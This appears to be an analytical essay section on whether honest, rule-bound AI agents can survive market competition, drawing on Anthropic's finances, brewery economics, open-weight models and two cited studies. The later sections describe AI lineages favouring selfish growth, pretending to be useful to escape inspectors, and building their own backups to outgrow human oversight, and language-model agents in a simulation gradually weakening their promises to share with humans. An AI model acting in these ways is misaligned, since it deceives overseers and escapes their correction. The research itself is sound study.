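Companies can pay for training with investors' money instead of current sales. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that the largest developers plan infrastructure that costs far more than their current profits. But investors supply this money because they expect rapid growth, so a developer confined to a slow-growing segment would struggle to raise it.

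### When the larger developer pulls ahead

Fixed costs produce increasing returns, so each dollar of spending goes further as a company grows. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's computing for training, research and internal use cost slightly more than its revenue. A year later, this spending had grown about fivefold but revenue had grown fourteenfold, so the spending was only about 36 per cent of revenue.

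A larger developer can use the difference to build a better model, which brings in more customers. Anthropic also expects models to do more of the work of building their successors. Thezvi reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If a better model helps build the next one, an early lead could keep growing.

A simple model shows what this does to a segment. Let R be the total revenue of constrained developers divided by that of unconstrained ones, and let k be the w that constrained agents would have in the segment if both kinds of developer were equally large. Then suppose

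w = k × R^a

where a measures how much a developer's size improves its agents. Constrained agents hold the segment only if R is above k^(−1/a). If k is 1.3 and a is 0.2, R must be above 0.27.

Constrained developers start with 30 per cent of spending and their rivals with 70 per cent, so R is 0.43 and w is 1.10. Dilution then shrinks R by 19 per cent a year, and w falls below 1 after just over two years. Regulated lenders still like honest agents as much as they did at the start, but the outside agents have become so much better that lenders would rather buy those. By then only a ban can keep the outside agents out, and it would leave the lenders with increasingly outdated agents.

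The value of 0.2 is an assumption, and size may matter less than it implies. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic almost certainly had much less computing capacity than OpenAI in 2025. It still overtook OpenAI among the businesses Ramp tracks, probably because programmers liked its models. A smaller developer can apparently beat a larger one by focusing on one group of customers' needs.

### Why small breweries survived

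The sociologist Glenn Carroll proposed in 1985 that specialists can benefit from the growth of their largest rivals. In an industry with increasing returns, large companies compete for typical customers, who account for most sales. Many of these companies fail or merge, and the few survivors sell products designed for the middle of the market. This leaves customers with unusual tastes without a suitable supplier, and small specialists can serve them without competing directly with a large company. Carroll's theory, called resource partitioning, predicts that specialists will survive better as the big companies become fewer and larger, a pattern he found among American local newspapers.

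In 2000 Carroll and Anand Swaminathan applied the theory to American beer. Mergers had left a handful of mass producers with most of the market, yet the number of breweries rose from fewer than a hundred around 1980 to well over a thousand by the late 1990s. Carroll and Swaminathan found that the two trends were connected, with small brewers becoming more numerous as the mass producers became more dominant. Small brewers also had an advantage that large companies couldn't easily buy, because many craft drinkers cared about who made the beer and how, and distrusted craft-style beers from those companies.

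The honest debt-collection agent meets some of the theory's conditions. Large developers build general agents for a wide range of customers, so they may neglect what a bank's compliance department wants. A small company could build an agent that keeps the right records and makes no false threats.

However, a small brewery needs only a few tanks, while training a frontier model takes more computing power than a small AI developer can afford. Large AI developers can also enter a niche much more easily than large brewers could. Anthropic sells Claude Fable and Claude Mythos from the same weights, and could add a version for debt collectors at little extra cost, which leaves few customers unserved. A specialist could still get some protection from customers who care who makes the product, but a bank chooses a supplier that will pass an audit, and a large company's name usually helps with that.

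Brewing also shows how small a successful niche can be. Independent craft brewers have survived comfortably on only about an eighth of American beer sales by volume, but mass producers still decide what most people drink.

### Starting from somebody else's model

Open-weight models remove much of the fixed cost. A developer can download a model for free, train it not to make false threats, test it and sell it. Suppose this costs $20 million a year. If the developer keeps 66 cents of each dollar of sales, it needs sales of about $30 million. Covering Anthropic's estimated development bill would take about $39 billion in sales, so the developer's segment can be more than a thousand times smaller.

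The free models are also good enough that Databricks made one of them, GLM 5.2, an everyday model for its programmers. In October Meta released Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model that runs on two desktop computers. Meta calls it the most capable American open-weight model so far.

The companies behind such models often spend far less than the leaders. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Companies that follow the frontier may be able to spend less because they can skip many of the experiments. If so, they should use a larger share of their research computing for final training runs. Epoch AI tested this by comparing MiniMax and Z.ai with the largest company. MiniMax's share was higher than the largest company's, but Z.ai's was not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

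Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, makes the GLM models and is a useful test of whether a sheltered segment can pay for a model. China Innovation Watch (2026), a newsletter, reports that the company gets 85 per cent of its revenue from systems that businesses run on their own premises, at a 59 per cent margin. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* infers from Zhipu's prospectus that a significant part of the revenue comes from government bodies and state-owned companies. Yet Zhipu lost more than $10 for every $1 of revenue. The company is young and spending ahead of its sales, but at that point its niche did not bring in nearly enough to pay for its models.

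Developers that build on GLM therefore depend on investors willing to cover Zhipu's losses. Meta makes no money directly from its open model either. If these companies stopped releasing weights, specialists could keep using the models they had already downloaded, but those would gradually fall behind the frontier.

Cheap open-weight models reduce the size a segment needs to support a company that adds a constraint to somebody else's model. They don't raise w in that segment, because the developer of a bluffing agent can download the same model. They may even hurt constrained developers that train their own models, such as Anthropic. Patience argues that open-weight models limit what the leading developers can charge even if few customers switch, because customers can threaten to. A developer that pays for safety research out of its profit margin then has less to spend on it.

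### Agents that need people to recover

Segment size might matter less if agents depended on people for something other than money. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies one such case, in which agents depend on people for help after a failure.

The model follows lineages, which are families of AI systems that share the same weights or training recipe. Each system either puts all its resources into copying itself or gives up some growth to do something useful for people. Occasionally a whole lineage fails at once, for instance because of a flaw in the shared weights. People then restore some of the systems, preferring those that have been useful. In the debt-collection market, lenders might switch off every agent built on a faulty model and reinstall only the honest ones after the repair.

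A lineage can do best by mixing useful and selfish behaviour. Suppose a failure happens once in 20 generations, where a generation is one cycle of training and deployment. Selfish systems multiply by 1.5 in a normal generation and useful ones by 10 per cent less, or 1.35. After a failure, people restore every useful system but no selfish ones. Over 20 generations with one failure, an entirely useful lineage grows about 300-fold. A lineage that is half useful and half selfish grows about 420-fold, even though it loses half its systems in the failure. An entirely selfish lineage grows fastest until the failure wipes it out.

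The share of useful behaviour that selection favours is

f = p / d − (1 − p) × (1 − s + h) / (2s − 1)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number, and 100 per cent if it gives more than 1. Here p is the chance of a shared failure in each generation, and d is the cost of being useful. People restore useful systems with probability s and selfish ones with probability 1 − s, so s measures how well they tell the two apart. Finally, h is how well a lineage can restore itself, relative to how well people can restore it. The table uses p = 0.05 and d = 0.1.

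| How accurately people choose (s) | Lineage can't restore itself (h = 0) | h = 0.2 | h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 31% | 3% |
| 95% | 45% | 24% | 0 |
| 90% | 38% | 14% | 0 |
| 80% | 18% | 0 | 0 |

Useful behaviour disappears well before AI systems can match people's ability to restore them. It also disappears if people often restore the wrong systems. General goodwill between people and AI doesn't help, because a selfish lineage benefits as much as a useful one from a prosperous human population.

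Lo and Zhao describe several ways the arrangement can break down. Lineages may invest in their own backups, and once that protects them more efficiently than being useful does, selection eliminates useful behaviour. People's capacity to help may also be limited, so each AI system receives less help as the number of systems grows, which has the same effect as a rise in h. If the systems can keep growing without any help, useful behaviour eventually disappears for good. This is also dilution, but here the constrained systems lose their advantage because the whole AI population has outgrown the people who rewarded them.

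People may also stop choosing carefully. Like the users in *Trust or Check?*, each person has a reason to leave the checking to others, because everyone benefits when somebody checks which systems were useful.

Lo and Zhao also examine penalties. Suppose being useful reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, pretending to be useful reduces it by 15 per cent, and inspectors misjudge one system in ten. If inspectors cut the growth of systems they judge selfish by less than about 12 per cent, selfish systems still grow fastest. If they cut it by more than about 56 per cent, pretenders grow faster than useful systems, because honest systems are sometimes penalised by mistake and good pretenders never are. Heavier fines for false threats could therefore backfire if examiners often punish honest agents.

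As Lo and Zhao say, these numbers illustrate the theory and are not forecasts. Nobody has measured how often shared failures happen or how accurately people respond to them. The model also leaves out the companies that decide which systems to deploy, and those companies have their own reasons to restore a profitable agent that bluffs.

### Agents that enforce the rules themselves

In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) asks whether AI agents could keep one another in line if they made all the decisions. The agents run farms that grow either barley or hops, and must trade with a farm of the other kind to make beer. Each agent then decides how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. New farms go to agents in proportion to what they invested, so agents that give more to humans leave fewer successors.

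Chassang ran this game with OpenAI's language model gpt-6-luna making every decision. Each agent followed a short written constitution, which agents revised after every round and new farms inherited. Trading partners could read each other's constitutions. All 100 farms started with the same rules. Chassang ran each version ten times, for 100 rounds each time.

| Rules at the start | Humans' share of the beer | Beer for humans | Total beer | Trades that succeeded |
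|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give humans at least half | 14% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Also refuse to trade with farms that don't share | 22% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Also refuse farms that aren't selective about their own partners | 27% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Share less and refuse less when others stop sharing | 33% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Generosity disappeared fastest without enforcement. Refusing to trade with selfish farms helped, but it also left barley and hops unused. The stricter rule in the third row therefore gave humans a larger share of a smaller total, but not significantly more beer.

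Chassang's theory explains why strict enforcers struggle when they are in the minority. If they refuse all selfish partners, each type can trade only with its own kind. A farm's growth depends on how easily it finds a partner and how much it keeps, so if enforcers also give away half their beer, they outgrow selfish farms only when they make up more than two thirds of the population. A few mutations can be harmless, but a run of bad luck that takes enforcers below two thirds sets off a collapse, and recovering from it is much harder.

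The rules in the last row of the table try to avoid this. An agent shares half its beer with humans if its partner promises to share, and 30 per cent otherwise. It applies its strictest trading rules only if farms gave humans more than 40 per cent on average in the previous round. These agents gave humans about a quarter more beer than the strict enforcers did, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Their approach resembles a promise to pause development if rivals do too.

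None of the rules lasted. In the first three versions, humans received only about 6 per cent of the beer in the last 20 rounds, and in the fourth their share also declined throughout. Agents usually weakened their promises or replaced them with notes about which seeds grew best, rather than dropping them outright.

In a sealed segment, enforcers would always meet each other, so they wouldn't need a majority in the wider market. But farms that give away half their beer would still grow more slowly than selfish farms outside, so their share of the total market would keep shrinking. Chassang notes that enforcement also can't work if production becomes heavily concentrated and integrated, because a company that grows its own barley and hops has no partner who could refuse to trade.
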